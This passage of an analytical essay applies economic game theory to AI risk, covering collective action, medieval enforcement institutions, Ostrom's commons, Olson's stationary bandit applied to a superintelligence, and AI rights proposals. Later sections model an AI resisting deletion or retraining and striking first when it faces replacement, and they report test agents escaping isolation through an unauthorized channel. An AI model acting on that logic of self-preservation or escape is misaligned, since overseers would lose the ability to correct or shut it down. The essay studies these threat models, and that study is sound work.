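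Other researchers have since borrowed from the same field. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare giving an AI system the right goals to writing a contract that can't cover every situation. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies agency theory to AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals, and argues that economists already have concepts for much of this behavior.

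### Cowen's demand for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen complained on the podcast EconTalk in May 2023 that after some 20 years of discussion about AI and existential risk, "there isn't a single model done". He wanted researchers to publish formal models so that others could examine the assumptions and test them against data. The summary in Cowen's *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023) also includes the worry that people who fear AI are too willing to give up freedom and strengthen the state to reduce an uncertain risk.

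Taken literally, Cowen's claim was wrong, because Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had published their race model ten years earlier. But that model assumes that an unsafe AI system causes a disaster and doesn't explain why it would. Many later economic models do the same. In *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*, for example, Charles Jones takes the risk as given and asks how much to spend on reducing it. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified, even if future generations are given no weight. *A basic economics style model of AI existential risk* responded to Cowen directly with a model meant for skeptical economists.

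Thompson goes further by modeling the AI system's own choice. His superintelligence gives no weight to human welfare, and it may trade with people, take some of what they produce, or take everything. In his model, the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the system or escape to a rival one, and it cares little about the future. Thompson states his assumptions explicitly, as Cowen demands. He also addresses Kulveit's objection about property, since in most versions of the model no court or government can restrain the AI system. But he assumes that human output remains worth having, which Kulveit's argument about copying calls into question.

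Such models are harder to test. A commenter on *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* asks how anyone ten million years ago could have used data to predict that the descendants of chimpanzee-like apes would threaten the descendants of ground sloths. This is a good reason not to expect a test of the whole argument, but researchers can test parts of it, and laboratory subjects have already played repeated prisoner's dilemmas and simplified AI races.

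According to the Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act Now*, Cowen has since joined hundreds of economists, AI researchers and technology figures in signing a statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. The statement warns of large-scale job losses, a different concern from human extinction.

### Can one index cover both?

Ali Dasdan's *The Tragedy of Productivity* tries to bring the two kinds of problem into one framework. It says that a "structural tragedy" needs several independent players whose choices harm one another. Each must gain by defecting whatever the others do, though all would prefer universal cooperation, and enforcement must be difficult. Dasdan rates the severity of each condition as low (10), medium (100), high (1,000) or extreme (10,000). He then multiplies the five numbers and takes the fifth root:

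| | Players | Harm to others | Pressure to defect | Collective loss | Enforcement difficulty | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Advanced AI** | High | High | Extreme | Extreme | Extreme | 3,981 |
| **Climate change** | High | High | Medium | Extreme | High | 1,000 |
| **Nuclear security** | Low | Extreme | High | Extreme | High | 1,000 |
| **Bank runs** | Extreme | High | High | Medium | High | 1,000 |

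Dasdan concludes that governing advanced AI is "orders-of-magnitude" harder than the other problems. By his figures, it is about four times as hard, which is less than one order of magnitude. Even that gap depends on his decision to make each step on the scale ten times the one before, which he calls somewhat arbitrary. If each step were twice the one before, AI would score about 1.5 times as high as climate change. Dasdan chose the ratings himself, and those for AI describe a future breakthrough. He puts today's competition between AI companies at about 1,000, although his ratings for it work out to 1,585.

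Bank runs are a more serious problem for the index. In Diamond and Dybvig's model, withdrawing is not always the better choice, so bank runs fail one of Dasdan's five conditions and should score zero by his own rule. Instead they score the same as nuclear security, even though deposit insurance has largely prevented them.

The ratings for AI also conflict with each other. Dasdan rates both the pressure to defect and the collective loss as extreme. But if the winner shares the loss, a large enough loss turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where neither side gains by defecting if the other cooperates. In the index, a larger loss only makes the problem look worse.

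Dasdan's comparison with arms control is better evidence that AI is harder to govern than nuclear weapons. Other countries can detect the tremors and fallout from nuclear tests, but developers can copy software and may be able to conceal how they train it. *Why AGI is not like climate change* adds that a country can deter a nuclear attack by threatening to strike back, but might have no way to retaliate against a rival that controlled a superintelligence. Still, training advanced AI takes a lot of computing power, which is easier to monitor than software. Dasdan calls oversight of computing power perhaps the most promising remedy. That is hard to reconcile with his rating of "extreme" for enforcement, which he defines as structurally impossible.

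## How institutions make cooperation hold

Enforcing an agreement takes money and effort, and most people would rather someone else provided them. Mancur Olson showed how general this problem is in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). People who share an interest often fail to act on it, even when they all agree on what to do.

Suppose a campaign for a new road would cost 100 and bring a village benefits worth 1,000. If five families share the benefits equally, each gets 200, so any one of them would gain by paying for the whole campaign. If fifty families share them, each gets only 20, so none would pay for the campaign alone. All fifty would be better off if each paid 2, but each would rather let the others pay.

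Olson concluded that a large group of self-interested people will not act in its common interest unless someone forces them to or separately rewards those who contribute. Ostrom writes that this conclusion became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Labor unions, for example, usually need some form of compulsory membership to survive. Small groups do better, but they still usually contribute too little, and the members with the most at stake contribute more than their share. If one of the five families owned half the land and stood to gain 500, the other four could safely leave that family to pay the bill.

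Critics replied that group size matters so much in this example because the families divide a fixed benefit. With clean air, one more person breathing it leaves no less for the rest. If a campaign for clean air cost 100 and was worth 200 to every family, somebody would have reason to pay for it in a village of any size. A large group may also achieve more in total even if each member gives less. The basic obstacle is therefore that a person may get back less than they put in. Force and rewards can make it worthwhile to contribute, but someone has to provide them.

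### A judge without force

Medieval merchants often traded with strangers whom no common ruler could punish. A merchant could sell poor cloth at a fair and leave before the buyer unrolled it. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) examines how a judge with no police could have kept these merchants honest.

In their model, every trade is a prisoner's dilemma. Two honest merchants earn 1 each, and two cheats earn nothing. A merchant who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, while the partner takes a loss. No two merchants meet twice, so a victim can't retaliate. Honesty could survive if everyone knew everyone else's record, because a merchant who cheated could be punished by the next partner. But if merchants know nothing about one another's past, they all cheat every time.

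A judge who keeps records can supply the missing information:

1. Before trading, each merchant may pay a fee, Q, to ask whether the other has any unpaid judgments.
2. The two merchants trade, and each is honest or cheats.
3. A victim who paid the fee may complain to the judge, at a cost of C.
4. If the complaint is valid, the judge orders the cheat to pay damages, J.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. Nobody can force payment.
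6. The judge permanently records any refusal.

Merchants deal honestly only with partners who have asked the judge and have no unpaid judgments. A cheat who refuses to pay therefore loses all future trade. Let F be what paying the damages costs the cheat, which may be more than the victim receives if, for instance, the cheat has to sell land in a hurry. The system works if

- **F ≥ α − 1**, so that cheating doesn't pay;
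- **J ≥ C**, so that victims bother to complain;
- **F ≤ (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ)**, so that the cheat would rather pay than give up future trade.

Damages must therefore be large enough to deter cheating but not so large that the cheat leaves for good. In one example from Milgrom and his co-authors, an honest trade earns 1, cheating earns 7, the fee is a third of the profit from an honest trade, complaining costs 3, and half of any payment is lost before it reaches the victim. Damages that cost the cheat 6 wipe out the gain from cheating, and the victim receives 3, just enough to make complaining worthwhile. With a discount factor of 0.9, future trade is worth ⅔ × 0.9/0.1, or 6, so the cheat is just willing to pay. With a discount factor of 0.8, future trade would be worth only 2.7, and the cheat would leave rather than pay.

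Every step is in the interest of the merchant who takes it. Merchants pay the fee because nobody will trade honestly with them otherwise, and because paying gives them the right to complain. This helps deter cheats, which benefits everyone, even if each merchant cares only about himself. If the system works, nobody cheats, so the fee is its only running cost.

A dishonest judge might threaten to record a false judgment against any merchant who refuses to pay a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which merchants expect that anyone who pays once will face the same demand forever, so they refuse and skip that trade, and the judge loses a fee. But this doesn't always work. In the example above, a merchant who refuses keeps future trade worth 6, while one who pays a small bribe, cheats a last partner and disappears earns almost 6.7. So a judge can be strong enough to deter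 ordinary cheating and still extort bribes.

Historians also dispute whether medieval trade worked like this. The model draws on the fairs of Champagne, which were the center of European trade around 1200. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public authorities enforced contracts there, and that the fairs rose and declined with those authorities' policies. Ogilvie and Carus (2014) reject the broader claim that private institutions successfully replaced public ones in the past. Truth on the Market's *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* mentions research that casts doubt on whether the "law merchant" ever existed as a legal code. Even Milgrom and his co-authors describe officials who controlled entry to the fairs and locked up cheats. So although their model is good evidence that records can make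 a weak judge effective, it does little to show that trade once managed without the state.

It also suggests that the state saved merchants the fee for checking every partner, because its courts could seize a cheat's property without those checks.

### Why merchants had to boycott together

A ruler strong enough to protect merchants can also rob them. Before a market exists, the ruler has good reason to promise foreign merchants safety, but once they arrive with their goods, the ruler may profit from breaking the promise. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side will later gain by breaking it.

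Merchants can refuse to return to a place where the ruler has mistreated them. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, argued that the threat of staying away is too weak when trade is flourishing, and that merchant guilds arose to strengthen it. Greif's later chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, sets out the model and the history in detail.

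To illustrate the argument with made-up numbers, suppose that x merchants visit a city each year and trade goods worth 2,000x − 10x². Trade peaks at 100,000 when 100 merchants come. The city taxes trade at 15 percent and spends 10 percent of its value on protecting the merchants, so it keeps 5,000 a year. Its discount factor is 0.8, so losing 1 in every future year is equivalent to losing 4 today.

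If the city leaves five merchants unprotected, it saves 500. If only those five stay away afterward, trade falls to 99,750, and the city loses 12.50 a year, a loss worth 50 today. The city therefore gains by breaking its promise. Each merchant's threat to leave is weak because the last few merchants add almost nothing to total trade.

Word of mouth doesn't solve the problem. Even if four friends of every victim also stay away, leaving one merchant unprotected saves 100 and costs only 50.

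If all 100 merchants leave, however, the city loses 5,000 a year, worth 20,000 today, and it can never save more than 10,000 by cheating them. Under a joint boycott, the city risks losing its average profit per merchant, which is large, instead of its profit on the last merchant, which is close to zero.

A boycott works only if someone tells the merchants when it begins and the merchants obey. During a boycott, the few merchants who still come are very valuable to the city, so it has good reason to treat them well. In this example, up to 66 merchants could trade there safely without help from the others. Suppose the city cheats 30 merchants, saving 3,000, and 66 of the remaining 70 ignore the boycott. The city then loses about 580 a year, which has a present value of about 2,300, less than the 3,000 it saved by cheating.

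Guilds punished members who refused to join collective action. German towns cut off food to Norway in 1284 after Norwegians plundered a German ship, and they posted ships in the Danish straits to stop smugglers. Bremen refused to take part, so the other towns shut its merchants out of their trading posts abroad. According to a chronicler, the embargo caused a famine that forced the Norwegians to make amends.

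The clearest evidence comes from Bruges, where the city repeatedly broke its promises to foreign merchants. In 1280 most of them moved their business to another town. Bruges gave way after two years and then respected the rights of the well-organized Italians and Spaniards, but it kept mistreating the Germans. The Germans' local association had no power over German merchants outside Bruges, so nobody feared its boycotts. By 1307 the German towns had learned to act together. They boycotted Bruges on their own for two years, and their trade there flourished for about fifty years afterward. When they organized another boycott in 1358, Bruges tried to break it by offering Cologne special privileges, but Cologne refused them.

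Security could matter more to merchants than taxes. In 1161 Genoa and a North African ruler signed a treaty that protected Genoese merchants and slightly lowered their customs duty. Genoese trade with the region had never exceeded 500 lire a year before the treaty, but rose to more than 1,000 after it.

These cases fit the theory well, but they don't show that guilds had to punish their own members in order to protect them. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011) found in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* that a guild needed only the power to limit its membership. Guilds also did harm, because an organization that can punish a ruler can usually punish competitors too. Once the Hansa, the league of German towns, had secured its members' rights, it used the same power to crush rival merchants.

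### Agreeing on what counts as a violation

The law merchant and guild models largely assume that people recognize cheating when they see it. But a buyer may regard a delivery that arrives ten days late as a breach of contract, while the seller regards it as bad luck. If buyers disagree about whether the seller cheated, they can't punish the seller together.

Hadfield and Weingast (2011) argue in *What is Law?* that law solves this problem and can do so without police. This requires an institution that classifies actions as wrongful or not in the same way for everyone, and enough ordinary people who act on its verdicts.

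In the model, two buyers deal with the same seller in every period. Suppose each buyer pays 10 in advance and proper delivery to each costs the seller 5.5, so cheating one buyer saves the seller 5.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, losing one buyer for the next period would cost the seller about 4, and losing both would cost about 8. A boycott therefore deters the seller only if both buyers join it.

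Proper delivery is worth 20 to a buyer, and the seller has a chance to cheat each buyer in one period out of five. If nothing deters the seller, a buyer expects to make 6 a period instead of 10.

After a bad delivery, the buyer A stops buying for two periods and announces whose rules it is following, such as those of a merchants' court. Even if the other buyer, B, has suffered nothing, it joins the boycott in the second period if the same rules would protect it well enough in future. B gives up an expected payoff of 6 for one period and can gain up to 4 in every later one, so it joins if the rules cover at least a sixth of what it considers bad deliveries. A boycotts for longer and can't be sure that B will join, so the rules have to cover more of what A considers bad deliveries, at least 70 percent if A thinks there is an even chance that B will join.

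Once buyers A and B have boycotted a cheating seller together, each has a selfish reason to do so again. If A ignored a later violation against B, B would conclude that the rules no longer suited A and would give up on them too. The seller would then go back to cheating both. Each buyer therefore punishes wrongs done to the other to show that they still support the rules that protect them both.

Hadfield and Weingast use this to explain several qualities that philosophers associate with the rule of law. The rules have to be general enough to attract B, whose needs A doesn't know. They have to be public and give one answer to each question, or the buyers will act on different verdicts. Neutral judges make those answers easier to predict. The rules have to be stable, since buyers won't give up profits now for protection that may not last.

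This generality need only extend to buyers whose help is needed to enforce the rules. Suppose a third buyer, C, arrives, but a boycott by A and B is still enough to deter the seller. The rules then don't need to protect C. If A and B are nobles and C is a peasant, a law that punishes only wrongs against nobles can be stable. If AI agents could enforce rules among themselves without human help, this model gives no reason to expect those rules to protect people.

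### Evidence from villages and laboratories

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics, collected cases of communities that had managed shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems, some for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she examined resources used by groups of 50 to 15,000 people.

In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Neighbors could easily check this, and the official who caught violators kept half the fine, which gave him a reason to enforce the rule. At Alanya in Turkey, about 100 fishers used to fight over the best spots. They then agreed to draw lots for spots every September and move one spot along each day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. They needed no inspectors, because the fisher whose turn it was would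 notice anyone who took the wrong spot.

Ostrom found eight features that the lasting arrangements tended to share. Everyone knew who could use the resource and where it ended. The rules suited local conditions, and most users had a say in changing them. Monitors were users or answered to users. Penalties started small and grew with repeated offenses. People could settle disputes cheaply, and the government let them make their own rules. Large systems were made up of smaller ones, with rules at each level.

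In 2010 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies of such communities and found good support for these principles. The cases refute the strongest reading of Olson, that people can't organize themselves without an outside power. They are weaker evidence about AI developers, who can hide their progress and may not get a second chance.

Experiments can separate the effect of punishment from everything else that villagers have in common. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter gave each member of a group of four 20 tokens per round. Each token put into a common pool paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so each token contributed benefited the group but left the contributor 0.6 tokens worse off. If everyone contributed all their tokens, each ended up with 32. If one member kept all 20 while the others contributed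 all of theirs, that member ended up with 44 and the others with 24.

In some rounds, members could see each other's contributions and pay to reduce each other's earnings. When the experimenters changed the groups every round, average contributions were 19 percent of the tokens without punishment and 58 percent with it. In groups that stayed together, 53 percent of subjects contributed nothing in the final round without punishment, while more than 80 percent contributed everything in the final round with it. People punished even in the changing groups, where they would not benefit if a free rider contributed more later.

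In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let people choose their institution. Over 30 rounds, 84 subjects repeatedly chose between a group that allowed punishment and rewards and one that didn't. Only about a third chose the group with punishment at first. Contributions in the other group collapsed, and by the end more than 90 percent of subjects were in the group with punishment, where they contributed nearly everything. Many of those who switched had been free riders.

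These results depend on who punishes whom. In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter reported results from the same kind of game in 16 cities. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from about 6 tokens out of 20 in Athens to 18 in Boston. In the least cooperative places, people often punished those who had contributed more than they themselves had, perhaps in revenge. People who can punish won't necessarily punish free riders. They also need to agree on what deserves punishment, as Hadfield and Weingast's model would predict.

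### Where institutions fail

Someone who punishes a free rider bears the burden alone, while everyone benefits from the free rider's better behavior, so punishment creates a free-rider problem of its own. The institutions described so far solve it in different ways. The medieval judge earns fees, guilds expel members who ignore a boycott, and the official at Törbel keeps half the fine. In laboratory experiments, people punish free riders largely because free riding makes them angry. That anger is a human trait that rationality doesn't require, so AI agents may not behave as if they shared it.

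Even effective enforcement may support a bad rule. According to the folk theorem in game theory, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium of a repeated game if the players are patient enough and each gets more, on average, than the others could force that player down to.

In the first prisoner's dilemma table, the two developers each get 3 if both test longer and 1 if both release early. If only one releases early, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose both test longer in odd rounds, while in even rounds the first developer releases early and the second still tests. If either ever breaks this rule, both release early forever. The first developer averages about 4 a round and the second about 1.5. The second would much prefer equal treatment, but 1.5 is better than the 1 it would get after a breakdown. If the discount factor is at least 0.85, neither gains by breaking the rule.

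A threat that sustains fair cooperation can also sustain exploitation. History, bargaining power and focal points help determine which equilibrium a group reaches.

A group stuck with a bad political arrangement often can't bargain its way out, even if the people who would gain from a better one could compensate those who would lose, because no court stands above the ruler to enforce the deal. Daron Acemoglu made this argument in "Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?" (2003). The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who had argued that private parties can reach efficient outcomes if bargaining is easy and a court enforces their contracts.

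Suppose a country produces 100 a year, of which the ruler takes 40 and the merchants keep 60. A reform would raise production to 150, but the ruler would have to give up power to the merchants. They could promise him 60 a year and keep 90, so both sides would gain. But once the ruler has given up power, the merchants have no reason to pay him. If he keeps enough power to collect the 60, he also has enough to take more, and merchants who expect this won't invest. So neither side can make a believable promise that would lead to the better outcome.

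Acemoglu and James Robinson later used this argument to explain why the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary obstructed railways and factories in the nineteenth century. Industry would have made their countries richer, but the rulers might have lost their thrones as a result. Merchant guilds partly solved such problems. Rulers often helped foreign merchants to organize, which makes more sense if a ruler attracted trade by giving merchants the power to punish him than if guilds existed only to bargain for a larger share.

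### What enforcement assumes about those it binds

All of these institutions threaten people with a future loss. The threat works only on people who can be recognized later, who have something to lose, and whose violations are discovered. Most adults meet these conditions well enough that economists rarely mention them.

Copying software most directly undermines lasting identity. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, points out that operators can copy AI agents, replace them or run them under changing names, which weakens reputation and makes penalties harder to enforce. In the law merchant model, if a cheat can return under a new name at a cost of k, the cheat will never pay damages greater than k, so merchants stay honest only if k is at least α − 1. In the earlier example, a new name would have to cost at least 6 times the profit from an honest trade. An AI agent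 may need only a new account to change its name, whereas a medieval merchant had to leave behind family, partners and hometown.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that human identity is partly a legal invention. The state of Qin, in what is now China, imposed surnames in the fourth century BCE so that it could tax and conscript people. Today, companies have to register before they can sue or be sued. AI agents have no comparable system yet, and Hadfield and Koh think building one will be essential.

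One way to make a registered agent accountable is to hold a person or company legally responsible for everything it does. Courts would then have an identifiable defendant, but the law seldom punishes people for what they could neither foresee nor prevent. An owner who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" may have little idea how it will do so. Another way is to treat the agent itself as a legal person, as the law already treats corporations. It could then be sued in its own name, but it would need assets that a court could seize.

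Assets could partly make up for weak identity. If every registered agent had to leave a refundable deposit of 6 in the example above, disappearing would cost it as much as paying the damages. The deposit per registration could stay the same however many copies an agent has, as long as each copy must register separately to trade. Without such a rule, excluding one copy would matter little to an operator with 999 others.

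Liability deters harm only up to the value of the assets a court can seize. Suppose an operator with $1 million in assets deploys an agent that has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $10 million, but the operator's expected loss is only $10,000. Larger deposits or compulsory insurance would narrow this gap, but no deposit could cover a catastrophe that also destroyed the courts.

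An agent might erase or falsify its history if nobody secures the records. Harry Pei, cited by Hadfield and Koh, found that when players can manipulate their records, cooperation always breaks down if the players are very long-lived but can sometimes survive if they are not. Keeping every record forever isn't clearly best either, because a permanent blacklist would punish an accidental breach as severely as a deliberate one. By contrast, the judge in the law merchant model clears a cheat who pays, and Ostrom's communities started with small penalties.

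AI agents might cheat in ways that people can't detect, and Hadfield and Koh suggest that other AI agents may be better at catching them. They also suggest that agents may have to trade only on approved platforms where someone can monitor them. Monitoring is difficult even for those who run the agents. Törnberg recounts that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing in supposed isolation found an unauthorized channel and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

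Törnberg proposes holding identifiable people or organizations accountable for their AI agents, with records of what each agent did and which model it ran on. He also treats rules that work among people as hypotheses to test on AI agents. Registration and liability would let existing courts restrain AI agents through their owners. They would do much less to restrain an agent with no owner, or one whose owner was too powerful for the court to control.

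## When a stronger party gains by sparing a weaker one

An AI system too powerful for any court to punish might still lose by robbing people, because people who expect to be robbed stop producing. Economists have studied the same problem with rulers.

### Bandits who settle down

In the 1920s the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed the people in his territory heavily and kept much of the money. He also fought the bandits who raided the territory, and most of his subjects apparently preferred him to the bandits. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) asked why anyone would prefer a thief who stays to one who leaves. He argued that a roving bandit takes everything he can carry, so people in his path have no reason to plant or build, and soon there is little to steal. A stationary bandit keeps other thieves out and takes from the same people every year, so he gains by taking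 only part of the crop so that they will grow another.

Olson called this stake in other people's output an "encompassing interest". It gives a ruler reason to provide services as well as to limit theft. An autocrat who collects a third of any rise in national income will spend another dollar on roads or policing as long as it raises that income by at least three dollars.

Suppose a country's output is 100(1 − t), where t is the tax rate, because people work less when they keep less. The ruler collects 100t(1 − t), which is highest when t is 50 percent. Output is then 50, of which the ruler takes 25. The subjects keep the other 25, a quarter of what they would have without taxes. The ruler could instead seize a whole untaxed crop of 100, after which nobody would plant again. A third possibility is that the ruler could replace its subjects with machines and earn 40 a round. The value of each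 choice depends on the ruler's discount factor:

| Ruler's choice | Discount factor 0.5 | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tax at 50 percent** | 50 | 250 | 2,500 |
| **Seize everything once** | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Replace the subjects** | 80 | 400 | 4,000 |

If replacement is impossible, a patient ruler, with a discount factor of at least 0.75, does better by taxing its subjects than by seizing their crop. A ruler who expects to be overthrown soon may seize the crop even if it is patient. At a discount factor of 0.9, four rounds of taxes are worth only 86, less than the crop, so a ruler will seize the crop if it expects to last four rounds but not if it expects to last five.

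A ruler's patience also limits how low a tax rate the ruler can credibly promise. If people expect a tax rate of t and plant accordingly, the ruler can collect that tax every round or seize the whole crop once. The ruler does at least as well by collecting the tax only if t is at least 1 − δ, where δ is the ruler's discount factor. This minimum rate is 10 percent when δ is 0.9 and 40 percent when δ is 0.6. Grossman and Noh (1988), in *Proprietary Public Finance, Political Competition, and Reputation*, reached the same general conclusion, that rulers who care more about the future can credibly keep taxes lower.

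McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, proved that a ruling majority takes less than an autocrat if its members also earn a living in the market, since taxes shrink their own earnings. In their example, a ruling group that earned a third of all market income would set a tax rate of 25 percent, and one that earned half would take nothing. A ruler's restraint therefore depends partly on how much of its own income comes from the economy it taxes.

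The last row of the table is the most important for AI. Once machines can earn the ruler more than its subjects can, no amount of patience on the ruler's part protects them. A more patient ruler has even more reason to replace them, because it places more value on the extra 15 it would earn in each future round. A ruler with a discount factor of 0.9 would pay up to 150 to replace its subjects with machines, and one with a discount factor of 0.99 would pay up to 1,500. The subjects would still be worth keeping if the machines didn't need their land, food or energy, because the ruler could then collect 40 from the machines and 25 from the people.

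Olson compared the stationary bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. But ranchers get rid of their cattle when the land is worth more for another use. Olson also noted that hunter-gatherers had little reason to conquer their neighbors or keep slaves, because a captive produced too little beyond his own food to make guarding him worthwhile. Hunter-gatherers could leave their neighbors alone, but a ruler who wanted the neighbors' land would have had no economic reason to spare the people living there.

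Tyler Cowen was never fully convinced by Olson's theory. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that the theory treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximizer, and offers Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Both ruled for decades, and millions of their subjects starved. An AI system with a single goal that wealth could advance might fit the theory better than they did, but an AI system could also have a goal that wealth can't advance, as dictators often do.

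### Weakening humanity's position step by step

Thompson applies Olson's reasoning to a superintelligence that wants zinc for making paperclips and doesn't care about the people who own it. He takes away people's means of defense one at a time, and finds some reason for restraint at every stage:

| What people can do | Why the AI might hold back | What it does if that reason is strong enough |
|---|---|---|
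| Punish theft | Punishment costs more than buying zinc | Buys the zinc |
| Move production to a rival AI's territory | It would lose the output of those who left | Takes only part |
| Neither punish nor leave | People would produce less in future | Taxes them |
| Refuse to produce a surplus, when the AI has only one chance to take it | There would be almost nothing to steal | Pays in advance |

The threat of punishment works only if people would carry it out. If punishing a theft costs them 30 and letting it go costs 50, they will punish it, so the AI will buy its zinc instead of stealing it. If letting it go costs only 20, they will let it go. Thompson therefore expects people to tolerate some small thefts, as societies tolerate some crime.

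In the second case, no government can punish the AI, but several equally strong AIs each control their own area. Let S be what the local AI gets in the round when it steals everything, T what it gets each round by taking only part, and s what it gets each round after people have moved some of their production away. It takes only part if

**δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)**

This condition has the same form as the one for cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If S is 100, T is 25 and s is 5, the AI's discount factor must be at least 0.79. The threat to leave also requires a rival that would take less, which Thompson assumes. If rivals agreed not to compete for people, there would be no such threat.

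In the third case, which is Olson's, one AI dominates and nobody can leave. The same formula applies, but s is now what the AI can still take from people who have lost their reason to work. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because its software can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. But an AI that expects a rival or a newer system to displace it has less reason to be patient, like a ruler who expects to be overthrown. Some safety researchers have suggested training AI systems to care only about the near future, to make them less likely to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could make a powerful system more destructive.

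A stronger party can show this kind of restraint and still treat the weaker one terribly. Thompson's argument is about avoiding total confiscation, and it does not rule out enslaving people. He includes slavery under the third case, and argues that a patient owner would give people food, healthcare and education to the extent that this raised their output.

In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same people. Thompson borrows a solution from the economist Peter Leeson's study of bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People produce only enough to live on, so robbing them isn't worthwhile. An AI that wants more has to pay them in advance, and people then produce the zinc they owe. If trading is worth 10 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 8, it will offer credit as long as it values the later delivery at least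 80 percent as much as an immediate one. Otherwise it leaves them alone at subsistence. By Thompson's own payoffs, people who are paid in advance do better than people who are taxed, although he describes people as worse off in each successive case.

All of these cases except the first depend on people continuing to produce something the AI wants. If it could seize the zinc mines and earn 40 a round by running them with its own machines, s would be higher than T, and it would not hold back at any discount factor. Thompson expects human output to stay valuable because of comparative advantage, the argument that Kulveit disputes.

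Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from people. It would have little reason to steal from them, but it might still poison their air or water as a side effect of its work, and he suggests they could pay it to stop. It's hard to see what they could offer such an AI. His conclusion that total predation requires enforcement, exit and patience to fail all at once is therefore too optimistic, because patience and the chance to leave protect people only while they are worth more to the AI than whatever could replace them.

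### Why the weakening side may strike first

Thompson keeps each side's strength fixed within each case. But while AI systems are improving, each side has to consider how strong the other will be later.

The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why states go to war when fighting destroys things they could have divided. One of his explanations is that the sides may misjudge each other's strength. Another is a commitment problem, which can cause war even if both sides have complete information. Robert Powell argued in 2006 that commitment problems arise when power shifts quickly.

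To see why, suppose the two sides divide 100 every round and have a discount factor of 0.9. A war would destroy a fifth of the total in every round and give the winner the rest, so at even odds, fighting now is worth 400 to each side. Now suppose one side knows that from next round on, it would have only a 30 percent chance of winning. Fighting would then be worth only 24 a round to it, and its rival would never have to offer more than that to keep the peace. Even if the rival gave up the entire 100 this round, peace would be worth only

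100 + 0.9 × 24/(1 − 0.9) = 316

The weakening side therefore attacks now. Both sides would have preferred a deal that gave the weakening side 45 every round, worth 450, and left 550 for the rising side. But once the rising side is stronger, it has no reason to keep giving 45 when 24 is enough. If the weakening side's chance of winning would fall only to 42 percent, a large concession now could prevent the war.

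In a conflict with AI, people would usually be the side losing power over time, which gives them a reason to shut down a capable system before it grows stronger. But an AI system may also be running out of time if its developer plans to replace it. Each side could then have a reason to strike first, and knowing that the other does too would make both more eager to do so.

### Making peace worth more than victory

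The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that the law makes this conflict more likely. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they point out that AI systems are property, so a company may delete or retrain one whose goals differ from its own, and the state will support the company if the system resists. They are concerned with AI systems of moderate power, which would have some chance of defeating people but couldn't do it cheaply. In their first model, each side can attack or ignore the other. Attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff:

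| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The threat of legal punishment doesn't help, because an AI that already expects people to destroy it has nothing more to lose.

Salib and Goldstein first consider giving AI systems a right not to be deleted. People could still make them work almost entirely for human ends, but would have to treat them somewhat better. If an AI that obeyed received a payoff of 1,500 and people received 3,500, the AI would obey instead of attacking, and people would keep exploiting it. But this depends heavily on the numbers. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, and people need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. If a successful one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the total would be too small to satisfy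 both. People would also be constantly tempted to remove the protection, because everything it gives the AI is taken from them.

They recommend different rights, to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. Their reasoning starts with an ordinary sale between a buyer and a seller:

| What happens | Payoffs without an enforceable contract (buyer, seller) | Payoffs with one |
|---|---|---|
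| Buyer pays, seller delivers | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Seller delivers, buyer doesn't pay | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Buyer pays, seller doesn't deliver | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Neither performs | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Without a contract, this trade is another prisoner's dilemma. A contract lets the injured party sue, so keeping the bargain becomes each side's best choice. The AI would need property rights to keep what it earned, and the right to sue so that people couldn't threaten to destroy it whenever they wanted a better price.

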